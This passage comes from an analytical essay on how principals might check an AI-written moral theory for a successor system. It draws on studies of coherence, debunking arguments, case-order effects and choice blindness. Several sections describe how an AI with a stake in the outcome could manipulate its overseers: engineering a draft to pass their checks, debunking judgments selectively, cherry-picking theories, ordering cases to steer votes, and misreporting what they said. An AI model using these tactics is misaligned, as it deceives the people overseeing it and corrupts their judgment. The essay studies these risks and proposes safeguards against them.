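Giving faithfulness a high weight brings the model close to the narrow test. Suppose the theory is an AI's draft, which the principals hold fixed while they decide which of k conflicting initial judgments to keep. If they keep m of them, the score falls by αA × m² ÷ n² for poor account and by αF × (k − m)² ÷ n² for lost faithfulness. The total loss is smallest when the share they keep, m ÷ k, is as close as possible to αF ÷ (αA + αF).

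With the weights from the example, principals who found nine conflicts would keep two of their judgments and give up seven. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.8 and account 0.1, they would keep eight and give up one. The draft would then still contradict eight things they believe, and they would presumably reject it. (Faithfulness alone is not enough for a test, however. If account had no weight, the principals would keep all their judgments and could adopt any simple theory, whether or not it matched them.)

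A simple calculation shows how often such a test can wrongly pass or reject a draft. Suppose the principals compare a draft with their judgments on 30 yes-or-no cases and accept it if it disagrees with at most two. Suppose also that their judgments are right 95 percent of the time, or 80 percent in a worse case, and that their errors are independent. An AI that knows all 30 judgments writes the engineered draft to match them.

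| Draft | Passes if 95% of judgments are right | Passes if 80% of judgments are right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81% | 4% |
| Honest mistake, wrong in 10% of cases | 19% | under 1% |
| Engineered to match the judgments | 100% | 100% |

When the principals' judgments are good, the test catches most honest mistakes and accepts most correct drafts. But if the principals misjudge a fifth of the cases, it almost always rejects the correct draft, because that draft corrects too many of their errors. People who share a widespread prejudice, who have the most to gain from moral reform, would be in this position.

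Principals who start out thinking a draft is equally likely to be correct or engineered become less confident that it is correct after it passes, because the engineered draft always passes and a correct one can fail. Their confidence falls from 50 percent to 45 percent with the better judgments and to 4 percent with the worse ones.

An engineered draft can match all 30 judgments and still give wrong answers to other questions. If the successor will also face ten yes-or-no questions on which the principals have no judgments, there are 1,024 ways to answer them, all of which fit the 30 judgments. An AI with an interest in the outcome could pick whichever it preferred. Judgments that the principals withhold for later checking limit this choice only if the AI cannot predict them.

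A preference for simple theories rules out some of these drafts, but a clever choice of words can make a strange theory look simple. Goodman's example is "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". A draft could similarly use "patient" to cover everyone in today's hospitals but not everyone in the hospitals the successor will run. Beisbart and colleagues suggest excluding such words from the pool. The model cannot detect them, because it treats each sentence as a unit with no internal structure.

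### The same verdicts for different reasons

An AI can reach the same verdicts as people through different reasoning, even without trying to deceive anyone. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 moral questions from ETHICS, a collection for testing language models. Three people from a pool of five answered each question, and so did seven language models. For three of the five types of question, the people and the models also chose the reasons for their answers from a fixed list.

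Three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89 percent of the questions. In one question, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says he needn't because he stole the car. All three people and seven models rejected this excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong.

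The same difference appeared across the questions about duties and excuses. People most often chose "irrelevant" (38 percent), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 percent). People also appealed to the duty to keep promises much more often than the models did.

These differences could matter in new cases. Someone who asks whether an excuse is relevant will reject any excuse that has no bearing on the toll, while someone who is reacting to the theft has, so far, no reason to reject an irrelevant excuse that is innocent. In the narrow test, the principals would see only that both gave the right answer about the stolen car.

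However, people also disagree with each other about reasons. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between the principles that two annotators chose, on a scale from 0 to 1. For everyday moral questions, the overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. For questions about duties, it was 0.27 and 0.24 respectively. The gap is real but modest, and all five people had a broadly Central European background. The reasons a model selects may not be what produced its verdict, and the study did not test whether the differences in principles lead to different verdicts in new cases. The study still shows that matching verdicts are weak evidence of matching principles, which is a problem for the narrow test.

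### When coherence improves accuracy

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence in favor of coherence. It studies how language models can become more accurate without being told which answers are right. The paper connects this to reflective equilibrium, although its procedure adjusts answers to one another directly, without a separate list of principles.

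They define the coherence of a set of answers as the probability of the whole set according to a language model, which they call the prior. In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries are each more popular, at 35 percent, but only 17.5 percent of people choose both. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the more coherent answer, though it is not the favorite for either food.

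To find coherent answers, a program repeatedly picks a question, discards the current answer and has the model write a new one with its answers to the other questions in view. Qiu and colleagues tried this with a small model on school mathematics problems. After 40 rounds, its accuracy had risen from 25 to 36 percent on average, and on separate problems it rose from roughly 30 to 40 percent. More rounds did not always help. The best round in each run came about halfway through and averaged 46 percent, though some of that difference is luck, because selecting the best of many noisy results raises the average. The text also became unnatural after many rounds.

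They explain the improvement by the knowledge already present in the prior. They also prove a guarantee for a procedure that balances coherence against fit to some questions with known answers. With probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) ÷ N)

where N is the number of known answers, and G is small when the prior already makes the correct answers probable. More exactly, G is twice the number of bits needed to write down the correct answers in a code based on the prior, plus about 1.44.

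Suppose the correct answers take 100 bits and we want the guarantee to hold with 95 percent probability. With 10,000 known answers, accuracy is at least 80 percent. With 100, the formula gives a minimum below zero, which guarantees nothing. Qiu and colleagues call this a worst-case result. They have not directly compared coherence with other ways of preventing a model from fitting its examples too closely.

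Principals judging an AI's values cannot easily use the guarantee, because they have no known answers. They could use their own considered judgments instead, but then the formula would guarantee agreement with those judgments, including the mistaken ones. They also have less reason to trust the prior. A language model's training text contains a lot of correct mathematics, but its moral content reflects what people happen to have written, and they have written very little about the welfare of AI copies. Qiu and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large when the new questions are unrelated to those with known answers.

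They consider the objection that their method might settle on a coherent but false view. They reply that the prior makes most such views improbable, and that people came to see slavery as wrong partly because it was inconsistent with universal human rights. That may be how it happened, but the inconsistency could count against slavery only once people had the idea of universal rights. A model trained only on writing from a society without that idea might rate the defense of slavery as more coherent than the case against it.

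One of their experiments comes closer to the problem of an interested party. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, and others it was told to make "incorrect but convincing". A much weaker model, judging the solutions one at a time, rated the deceptive ones as more probable. But when the researchers measured how much more probable each group of about five related solutions was together than separately, the honest groups scored higher, meaning that their solutions fitted together better.

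Qiu and colleagues go too far in concluding that making answers plausible together across many related questions amounts to being truthful, because this holds only if the prior gives the truth the highest joint probability. GPT-5 also had no chance to adjust its false solutions to the coherence score, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a model trained to deceive. An AI that could score its own drafts would discard the incoherent ones. If it also supplied the prior, it could decide what counted as coherent. Qiu and colleagues even suggest choosing a different prior to favor traits other than truthfulness. Principals would learn more from a coherence score if they chose the questions and the scoring model themselves and the AI could not test drafts against them first.

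## The footbridge argument: how the wide test lets a theory overturn a judgment

Debunking arguments can determine the outcome of the wide test, but the computer model cannot directly represent them. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer based one such argument on the case of a runaway trolley about to kill five people.

In the switch case, a bystander can save five people from a trolley by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, she can save them only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people say she should throw the switch but not push the stranger, although both acts kill one person and save five. This is awkward for utilitarians, who think the right act is the one with the best consequences, because their principle recommends pushing.

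Philosophers have looked for a moral difference that would justify both answers. One suggestion is that pushing uses the stranger as a means, while the person on the side track is just in the way. But in another version, the side track loops back toward the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on it. Most people still approve of throwing the switch, even though this uses that person as a means too.

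Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, suggests that there is no moral difference to find. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People reject pushing because the thought of killing someone with their own hands provokes a strong, automatic emotional response. The thought of throwing a switch does not.
2. This response evolved in small groups, whose members could harm each other only at close range, for instance by hitting or strangling.
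3. It makes no moral difference whether a method of killing existed a million years ago or became possible in the last two centuries.
4. The difference in people's reactions therefore gives no reason to think that the two cases differ morally.
5. One death is a lesser tragedy than five, and this judgment comes from reason, not from an evolved emotion.

Singer concludes that the bystander should push the stranger. If he is right, the footbridge case no longer counts against utilitarianism. He does not claim that evolution justifies any moral view, and he grants that brain data alone cannot prove a moral view right or wrong. The argument also needs moral premises, which the third and fifth steps supply.

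### Greene's experiment

Singer's evidence for the first step came from Joshua Greene, then at Princeton. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and four colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered 60 dilemmas. Each of the two experiments had nine participants.

Some of the dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. Two coders sorted the moral ones into "personal" and "impersonal". The personal dilemmas included the footbridge case, taking one person's organs to save five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal ones included the switch case and keeping the money from a lost wallet. For each dilemma, participants said whether the proposed action was appropriate.

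Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion, and less in some areas linked with working memory. Greene also predicted that anyone who approved of a personal harm would answer slowly, because she would have to overcome her emotional response. People are slow for a similar reason when they have to name the ink color of the word "red" printed in green. In the second experiment, "appropriate" answers to personal dilemmas did take significantly longer than "inappropriate" ones, but there was no significant difference for the other dilemmas.

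Nine people is a very small sample, but the finding has other support. A table in *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* lists a later study by Greene's group, with 38 participants, that also found brain areas more active during personal judgments. A bigger problem is that taking organs and emptying lifeboats differ from keeping a wallet in many ways besides physical closeness.

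Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the differences in brain activity followed the type of dilemma, not the answer. The 2001 scans therefore gave no evidence that people who approved of pushing used different parts of the brain from people who refused. Quinlan and Cohen also object to inferring how people reasoned from what they chose, since they might have answered at random, made a mistake, or reasoned in some other way. In an experiment with 261 participants, *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* found that both personal and impersonal dilemmas increased readers' negative emotions.

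Emotion probably affects the footbridge judgment. The evidence is much weaker for Singer's further claim that people who would push have used reasoning to overcome an emotion. He bases that claim on their slower answers and on preliminary scans from Greene's later work. Greene's 2001 paper calls its conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

### Two ways to discredit a judgment

In *Fresh Air?*, the philosopher Folke Tersman (2007) separates two arguments that Singer conflates. Singer might mean that emotion distorts moral judgment, as alcohol distorts what a drunk man sees when he reports a UFO. Tersman finds this weak because someone may need empathy to notice which interests are at stake, and because we have no independent access to moral truth that would show whether emotion makes people less accurate.

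Tersman prefers to read Singer as claiming that we can explain the footbridge judgment without assuming that it is true. He compares this to the trial over the murder of Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister. Palme's widow identified a suspect in a line-up, but she had already heard that the suspect was an alcoholic, and only one man in the line-up fitted that description. The appeal court acquitted the suspect. She may have picked the right man, but her choice was no longer good evidence that she had.

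Bayes' rule makes this more exact. For a judgment, the ratio that matters is:

chance of making the judgment if it is true ÷ chance of making it if it is false

A fully successful debunking argument brings the ratio down to 1. Suppose a person would otherwise think pushing is equally likely to be right or wrong, and her reaction, with a ratio of 9, makes her 90 percent sure it is wrong. If an argument fully debunks the reaction, her confidence falls to 50 percent, not to 10 percent. So Singer's argument can remove an objection to pushing, but he needs his fifth step to show that pushing is right.

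Tersman also points out that explaining a judgment can mean explaining why people hold it or why it is true. The age of a method of killing may explain why people object to pushing, but something else could make pushing wrong.

Tersman then applies the argument to the fifth step, which Singer compares to an axiom of the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Tersman replies that early Christians taught love beyond family and tribe, which helped their religion spread through an empire of many peoples. This heritage, he says, could explain why impartiality seems obvious to us. Singer can hardly dismiss this kind of explanation, because he uses it himself to cast doubt on common views about suicide and euthanasia. And people who think of badness as a quantity will find five deaths worse than one because five is the larger number.

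Reasoning does not make a judgment safe either. Tersman remarks that a clever believer in angels can reach reasoned conclusions about how many of them can dance on a needle. He thinks a consistent debunker will end up doubting every moral claim unless someone can show how moral facts influence moral beliefs, as light reflected from a surface influences beliefs about its color, and he doubts that anyone can show this.

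### Whether the wide test is empty

Singer meant his argument partly as an objection to reflective equilibrium, which he thinks gives our moral judgments too much weight. Tersman replies that the wide version can accommodate the objection. The method already excludes judgments that bias or ignorance has distorted, so if emotion turns out to distort judgments too, people can exclude those as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the option of admitting the footbridge judgment and then revising it in light of the evolutionary theory.

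Singer expected this reply. He does not object to a version wide enough to let people reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, but he calls it "close to vacuous", because judgments that can change so much do little to determine which theory people accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports similar complaints from Joseph Raz, who says that the method merely sends us back to ordinary philosophical argument, and Tristram McPherson, who says that it absorbs disputes about method instead of settling them.

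Scanlon, also quoted there, thinks the charge is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. Under the method, people still may not treat any class of judgments as justified before reflection begins, or leave out any class of considered judgments. Tersman adds that the method conflicts with moral particularism, the view that moral beliefs need no general principles to justify them.

If the wide test is a theory of justification, Scanlon's answer succeeds. It also gives principals the useful rule that an AI may argue against their emotional judgments one by one but may not ask them to agree in advance to ignore them all. But as a check on an AI's draft, the wide test is still open to Singer's complaint, because it rules out almost no draft because of its content. A draft fails only if the principals still reject it after hearing the arguments, so the result depends on which arguments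 they hear and how well they judge them.

### How often the wide test goes wrong

The wide test is useful because it can accept moral reforms that the narrow test would reject. We can roughly estimate this benefit using the earlier example, in which the principals check a draft against 30 cases, allow at most two conflicts and misjudge a fifth of the cases.

Now suppose the principals hear debunking arguments before they decide, and a judgment they discard no longer counts against the draft. Discerning principals discard 80 percent of the mistaken judgments that conflict with the draft and keep all the sound ones. Undiscerning principals discard 80 percent of both kinds. The table compares a correct draft with one that gives the wrong answer in nine of the 30 cases. The figures are invented, and the calculation treats the cases as independent.

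| Draft | Passes the narrow test | Passes the wide test, discerning principals | Passes the wide test, undiscerning principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4% | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong in nine cases | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 60% |

The wide test is far better than the narrow one when the principals are discerning. If they are undiscerning, passing the wide test raises the probability that a draft is correct from 50 percent to only about 60 percent. Principals cannot easily tell which kind they are, because both kinds treat correct drafts the same way and find the arguments convincing.

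Unlike the narrow test, the wide test can also wrongly pass a draft that openly contradicts the principals' judgments, if the AI then persuades them to give those judgments up.

### Selective debunking in the hospital case

In the hospital case, the AI could answer the principals' objection to equal welfare with an evolutionary debunking argument. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider the possibility that people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation open to their ancestors. The AI might say that, if so, the principals' judgment reflects who could help their ancestors survive rather than who matters morally.

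This may be a good argument. But the case for the draft depends on other judgments that someone could attack in the same way, and the AI does not mention them.

| Judgment | Effect on the draft | A possible debunking explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital may not sacrifice a patient to benefit AI copies | Opposes it | People evolved to favor those they could cooperate with |
| Everyone's good matters equally | Supports it | A religion that taught this spread because it suited a mixed empire |
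| Harm to many is worse than the same harm to one | Supports it | People treat badness as a quantity, so larger numbers seem worse |
| An AI that describes its suffering probably suffers | Supports it | People evolved to detect minds from behavior and sometimes see them where there are none |

Suppose the principals start with even odds that the draft is correct. Each of the three supporting judgments doubles the odds, and the firmer judgment about the patient divides them by eight. If the judgments are independent, the odds stay even, since 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 8 = 1. Once the AI has debunked the judgment about the patient, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 percent confidence. If it had debunked all four judgments, confidence would have stayed at 50 percent.

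The AI can do this without saying anything false. Principals who checked its argument line by line would find no error, because the choice of target is what misleads them.

### Applying one standard to every judgment

A natural remedy is a symmetry test, in which the principals apply the same debunking standard to every judgment that affects their decision. They first restate the AI's argument as a general rule that does not mention the disputed judgment. In the hospital case, the rule might be to give no weight to a judgment that people would probably hold whether or not it was true. They then list all the judgments they rely on, including those that support the draft and those that the debunking argument depends on. Finally, they look equally hard for an explanation of each one and apply the rule to the whole list.

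The principals are at even odds whether all four judgments in the table fail or all four survive, so the AI gains nothing from having attacked only one. If all four fail, the principals must look for other evidence. Tersman's reply to Singer is essentially a symmetry test between the footbridge judgment and Sidgwick's axiom.

However, the test cannot require equal results. A slaveholder's belief that slavery is just serves his interests, while an abolitionist's belief that it is unjust usually does not serve hers, so a fair standard may discredit one and spare the other. Singer would say that a fair standard can likewise discredit the footbridge judgment and spare the axiom. An uneven result is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that anyone has cheated.

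An AI can exploit this by choosing the standard for discrediting judgments instead of choosing which judgment to discredit. A rule against relying on evolved emotions casts doubt on the judgment about the patient, while a rule against ideas inherited from religion casts doubt on the belief that everyone's good matters equally. Principals would be safer if they chose several standards before they saw the draft, though they would still have to decide how strict to make them. A very strict standard leads to Tersman's general doubt and leaves them with no judgments to use, while a very lax one never discredits a prejudice.

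The test also depends on who looks for the explanations. An AI asked to debunk the judgments that support its own argument could do the job badly, and the principals might conclude that no better explanation exists. The principals can also apply the test fairly and still be wrong if the AI has made up the psychological findings behind its argument.

### Support that only looks independent

Daniels also requires a background theory to have support of its own, which offers another defense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the independence constraint and illustrates it with the judgment that nobody should be very badly off. Someone uses this judgment to support a principle of justice that says the same thing. She then defends the principle with two theories that together imply it. One is that nobody should be badly off except through genuine choice, and the other is that nobody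 is responsible for their choices. But if she believes the theory about responsibility only because she already thinks that nobody should be very badly off, she has counted the same judgment twice.

In the hospital case, the constraint would exclude a theory of personal identity that counts each AI copy separately if the only reason to accept it were that it supports the draft. Tersman notes that Daniels did not count purely empirical theories, such as Singer's evolutionary story, as background theories. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes non-moral theories, and principals have good reason to apply the constraint to those too.

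DePaul thinks the constraint is superfluous, because a person who invented her background beliefs to suit her moral judgments would not be following the method. That may be true of someone reasoning alone, but when an AI supplies the theories, the principals can follow the method sincerely even if the AI invented those theories to suit the moral judgments.

Daniels mainly wanted to exclude principles that fit our judgments only by accident, rather than to prevent deliberate circularity. Scientists similarly distinguish laws of nature from coincidences by checking whether they fit neighboring theories. DePaul answers that people could detect such accidents by considering enough cases, and Margaret Holmgren suggests that checking both theories and more cases may be better than doing either alone. Her suggestion seems right for an AI's draft, provided that the AI chooses neither the cases nor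 the theories.

The proviso matters because an AI can satisfy the constraint and still mislead. Suppose ten background theories, each with its own evidence, bear on a draft. Each theory has a 70 percent chance of favoring the draft if the draft is correct and a 30 percent chance if the draft is wrong, independently of the others.

| Who chooses three theories | All three favor a correct draft | All three favor a wrong draft | Confidence after a favorable result, from even odds |
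|---|---|---|---|
| The principals, before they know what the theories imply | 34% | 3% | 93% |
| The AI, after searching all ten | 99.8% | 62% | 62% |

Each theory the AI presents in this example has real support independent of the draft. The constraint does not help, because it applies to how a theory relates to its evidence, not to how the AI picked the theory. Principals can protect themselves better by deciding which theories to consult before they know which ones help the AI, or by asking to see all ten.

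### Debunking arguments and the AI's own values

Dale and Saad raise a related concern, that debunking arguments could change an AI's values after its developers had successfully aligned it. They distinguish local arguments, which target particular values such as retribution or favoring one's own species, from global ones, which target all moral values. If a global argument succeeded, nobody would know what values to give an AI. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible, partly because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up most of what one believes.

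Defining correct values as those people would endorse on reflection does not remove the problem. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would drop this belief if she knew how it had evolved. By that definition, evidence about how the belief evolved is evidence against it.

They doubt that developers could hide debunking arguments from a capable AI, because it could find or reconstruct them. Training it to accept some of these arguments is also risky. An AI that had learned to reject tribal prejudice might go on to reject warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. It might also seek out the arguments most likely to move its values in a direction it already preferred. Even if each change were acceptable by itself, a series of them could leave the AI badly misaligned.

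Principals face a similar risk when an AI chooses which arguments they consider. They could approve each revision and still end up with values they would have rejected at the start, so they need to check each step and also compare their final judgments with their initial ones.

Dale and Saad recommend that an AI err toward changing its values too little. They argue that responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding well will not make a dangerous one safe. They also want human overseers to be able to correct the AI later. Principals could similarly keep the patient's protection while they investigate further. But if they could not correct the successor later, and AI systems do have welfare, keeping a mistaken judgment could cause lasting harm too.

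Dale and Saad propose making an AI more cautious by using a "parliament" of AIs with different moral outlooks, which acts only when a large share of its members agree. They suggest trying this with three copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Researchers would give the copies made-up evidence that the belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional. Dale and Saad describe this test but report no results. They warn that members who debate each other might fall into groupthink or collude.

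A similar test could show how well the principals recognize misleading debunking arguments. A colleague could plant such arguments against judgments that everyone involved regards as certain, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, and record how often the principals abandon those judgments. The result would be less informative about new questions, such as the welfare of AI copies, because people hold their judgments on them less firmly and nobody knows which of those judgments should survive.

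## Experiments with case order and altered answers

The principals can at least examine a misleading debunking argument. But psychologists have also shifted people's moral judgments without offering any argument. In some experiments they only changed the order of the cases, and in others they secretly reversed answers that people had just given.

### The order of the trolley cases

People judge the switch case more harshly if they have just considered pushing the stranger off the footbridge. Until the early 2010s, researchers had found such effects almost entirely in people with no philosophical training. Philosophers could reply that their own judgments were steadier, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defense. This defense matters to principals too, since they might hire ethicists to check an AI's draft.

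In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. Some pairs compared diverting a runaway trolley by flipping a switch with stopping it by pushing someone in front of it. Others concerned moral luck, such as drunk driving that harms nobody and the same driving when it kills someone. Others compared acts with omissions, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. The order affected the judgments of all three groups about equally.

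In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that people who first saw the pushing version of the trolley problem called it bad and then tended to rate throwing the switch as equally bad. Those who first saw the switch version found it acceptable but did not extend this approval to pushing, and only about half of them rated the two acts alike.

At the end, the participants said whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among philosophers who had seen the switch case first, 62 percent endorsed it, compared with 46 percent of those who had seen the pushing case first. When the trolley and moral luck cases both came in the order that encouraged people to see a difference, 70 percent endorsed it, compared with 28 percent when both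 came in the opposite order. Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics showed a similar gap, at 62 and 29 percent.

All the philosophers had read the same cases before they answered. Schwitzgebel concludes that some chose a principle to rationalize judgments that the order of the cases had already shaped. If he is right, reflective equilibrium may have the same problem, because it also fits principles to judgments.

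### A larger study of expertise and reflection

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the experiment with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged the switch case and one other case, in random order. In the other case, someone saved five people either by pushing a hiker into the trolley's path or by pulling a lever that dropped a person into its path through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

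| Case | Average rating if seen first | Average rating if seen second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The judgment about pushing hardly changed, while the average for the switch case moved from slightly good to slightly bad. People were also much more likely to give two cases the same rating if the switch case came second. The proportion who did so rose from 24 to 45 percent when the other case was pushing, and from 46 to 70 percent when it was the trapdoor.

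Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, while the others spent 49. Reflection affected their answers, since 39 percent gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 54 percent of the others. But it did not measurably reduce the effect of order.

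The order effects were about as large in philosophers as in everyone else, even in philosophers who claimed expertise on these very cases or said that their opinions had been stable beforehand. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases alike when the switch case came first and 56 percent when it came second. The other philosophers shifted less, from 42 to 52 percent, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

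A minute and a half is still far less reflection than principals would presumably give to a successor's values. The study was large enough to detect even a small difference between philosophers and other people, but less able to detect differences among kinds of philosopher. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the result surprising, and remain inclined to think that the effect must disappear at some level of expertise.

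One could also object that changing one's mind between cases is sometimes reasonable. Someone who has just thought about pushing may notice for the first time that throwing the switch also kills a person, and reflective equilibrium encourages such comparisons. But once she has considered both cases, their order should no longer matter. The objection also applies less well to philosophers who had known the trolley problem for years and had little to learn from reading it again.

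### Effects on principles

The finding about principles is less secure than the finding about cases. In the 2015 study, 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when they saw the switch case first and 62 percent when they saw it second, which is no real difference. Among the other participants, the figures were 51 and 58 percent, a small shift opposite to the one Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted.

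This does not refute the earlier result, because the new study used a different mix of cases and told half the participants to reflect. It also included only 66 philosophers who judged the pushing case without those instructions and did not already know about this kind of research, too few to confirm or rule out a difference of 16 percentage points. But one study now supports the claim that the order of cases can determine which principle people adopt, and a larger one failed to find the effect.

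The choice of cases had a clearer influence. Participants also said whether harming one person face to face to help several is better or worse than doing so less personally. Among philosophers who had read the trapdoor case, 32 percent said harming face to face was better, compared with 22 percent of those who had read about pushing. Non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect more often after the pushing case (60 percent) than after the trapdoor case (50 percent), although the doctrine treats the two cases alike. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that pushing seems so much worse than throwing a switch that people want an explanation, and that the doctrine conveniently provides one.

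*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested whether one case is enough to change a general belief. The belief, which most people strongly endorse, was that in life-or-death situations people should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". The counterexample was taking one person's organs to save five dying patients, which almost everyone rejects.

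In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. The last story was the organ case for one group and a story with no moral content for the other. Everyone then rated six statements, including the one about saving lives, on a slider that showed no numbers, so that their answers would be hard to remember and repeat. About six hours later, 67 of them rated the statement about saving lives again. Those who had read the organ case agreed with it less than the other group did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay.

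In a second experiment, some people rated the statement only after the delay. Even then, if one reader of the organ case and one member of the comparison group were picked at random, the comparison group member would agree with the statement more strongly about 67 percent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. The readers of the organ case had apparently revised their belief without anyone asking them about it.

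About two thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return, though Horne and colleagues found no reliable difference between their first ratings and those of the people who did. Horne and colleagues also asked nobody for a rating before the stories, so they inferred that individuals had changed their minds from a difference between groups. They acknowledge that some people may not have realized at first that "whatever means necessary" included killing someone. The organ case may have made that clear to them.

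None of these people reasoned badly. A counterexample is a good reason to doubt a principle, and reflective equilibrium would be useless if people ignored counterexamples. But somebody has to choose which counterexamples people see, and someone who wanted them to keep the principle could have left out the organ case.

### Answers that people had not given

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, changed participants' answers rather than the questions. Participants filled in a paper survey about moral principles and moral issues then in the news. The form used a hidden magic trick to reverse two of the views each person had just stated. The researchers then recorded whether people would endorse and defend the reversed views as their own.

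Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of their two. Many then argued coherently and unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness." *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on it, in which people chose the more attractive of two women's faces and then explained their choice. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the picture they had turned down. They failed to notice 87 percent of these swaps at the time, and 70 percent were still undetected after the experiment ended. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

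*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains, and that people may even come to like the rejected option more after a swap. However, researchers measured those preferences within seconds of the choice, so they are much weaker evidence of a lasting change than the six-hour difference in the organ experiment.

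The moral survey's results could mean that many people's moral views are weaker than they sound. They could also mean that people trust a form filled out in their own handwriting, or that they would rather defend an odd answer than admit a mistake in front of a researcher. In each case, arguing well for a view is poor evidence of having held it before. Principals who defend their final judgments fluently may therefore be wrong about what their initial judgments were.

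Principals deciding on a successor's values would presumably care more than people filling in a survey, so they might notice more of the altered answers. However, the study of children and adolescents did not find that self-relevance made a difference.

### How an AI could use these effects

To exploit choice blindness, an AI would have to misreport what the principals had said. It might misreport them by accident when summarizing a long discussion, for example by turning "we doubt that copies count separately" into "we are open to counting copies separately". If the principals accept the summary and begin to argue from it, they adopt the misreported view as their own.

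An AI could also exploit the order of cases, because a moderate effect on individuals can largely settle a vote. Suppose nine principals decide independently and respond like the people in the 2015 study who judged the trapdoor and switch cases. A majority will rate the two cases alike about 40 percent of the time if they see the switch case first, and about 90 percent of the time if they see the trapdoor case first.

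However, changing the order of cases can steer people's judgments only so far. An AI could begin with milder cases to get its principals to accept sacrificing a hospital patient, but putting the milder case first moved the judgment about pushing by only 0.3 points. The AI would have more success with judgments that people hold less firmly. These probably include whether two identical copies of an AI count as two beneficiaries, although nobody in these experiments considered that question.

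Case order can also have the unexpected effect of weakening support for a principle. In the 2012 study, philosophers who saw the pushing case first condemned both acts and were then less likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect. An AI could likewise start with the most disturbing hospital case. The principals would reject it and several milder ones, and might conclude that it makes no difference whether a death is a means or a side effect. They would then have given up a principle they could have used to protect the patient when the AI later argued from total benefits.

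### A sealed record of initial judgments

One safeguard is for the principals to write down their judgments before they see the draft or discuss it with the AI. Each would record her verdict on every case, her confidence in it, and her main reason. Someone outside the process would keep the records where neither the AI nor the principals could change them, and open them only after the principals had reached a decision.

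The record directly addresses choice blindness because principals can read what they wrote instead of relying on their memory or the AI's summary. They could also use it to compare their final judgments with their initial ones and check their reasons for each reversal.

People will change some of their answers even if nobody steers them. To measure this, a second group could answer the same questions twice without seeing the draft. If the principals reversed six of 30 judgments and the second group typically reversed four, the draft and the discussion would account for only about two of the six.

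Principals cannot tell from a sealed record whether a revision was an improvement, because people would move toward a correct draft just as they would toward an engineered one. If principals treated every departure from the record as suspect, they would be applying the narrow test again.

The record also covers only the questions someone thought to ask. The first answers may depend on the order of the questions, or on months of earlier conversations with the same AI. Sealing the answers preserves them but does not remove any influence that had already shaped them.

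### Random order for separate groups

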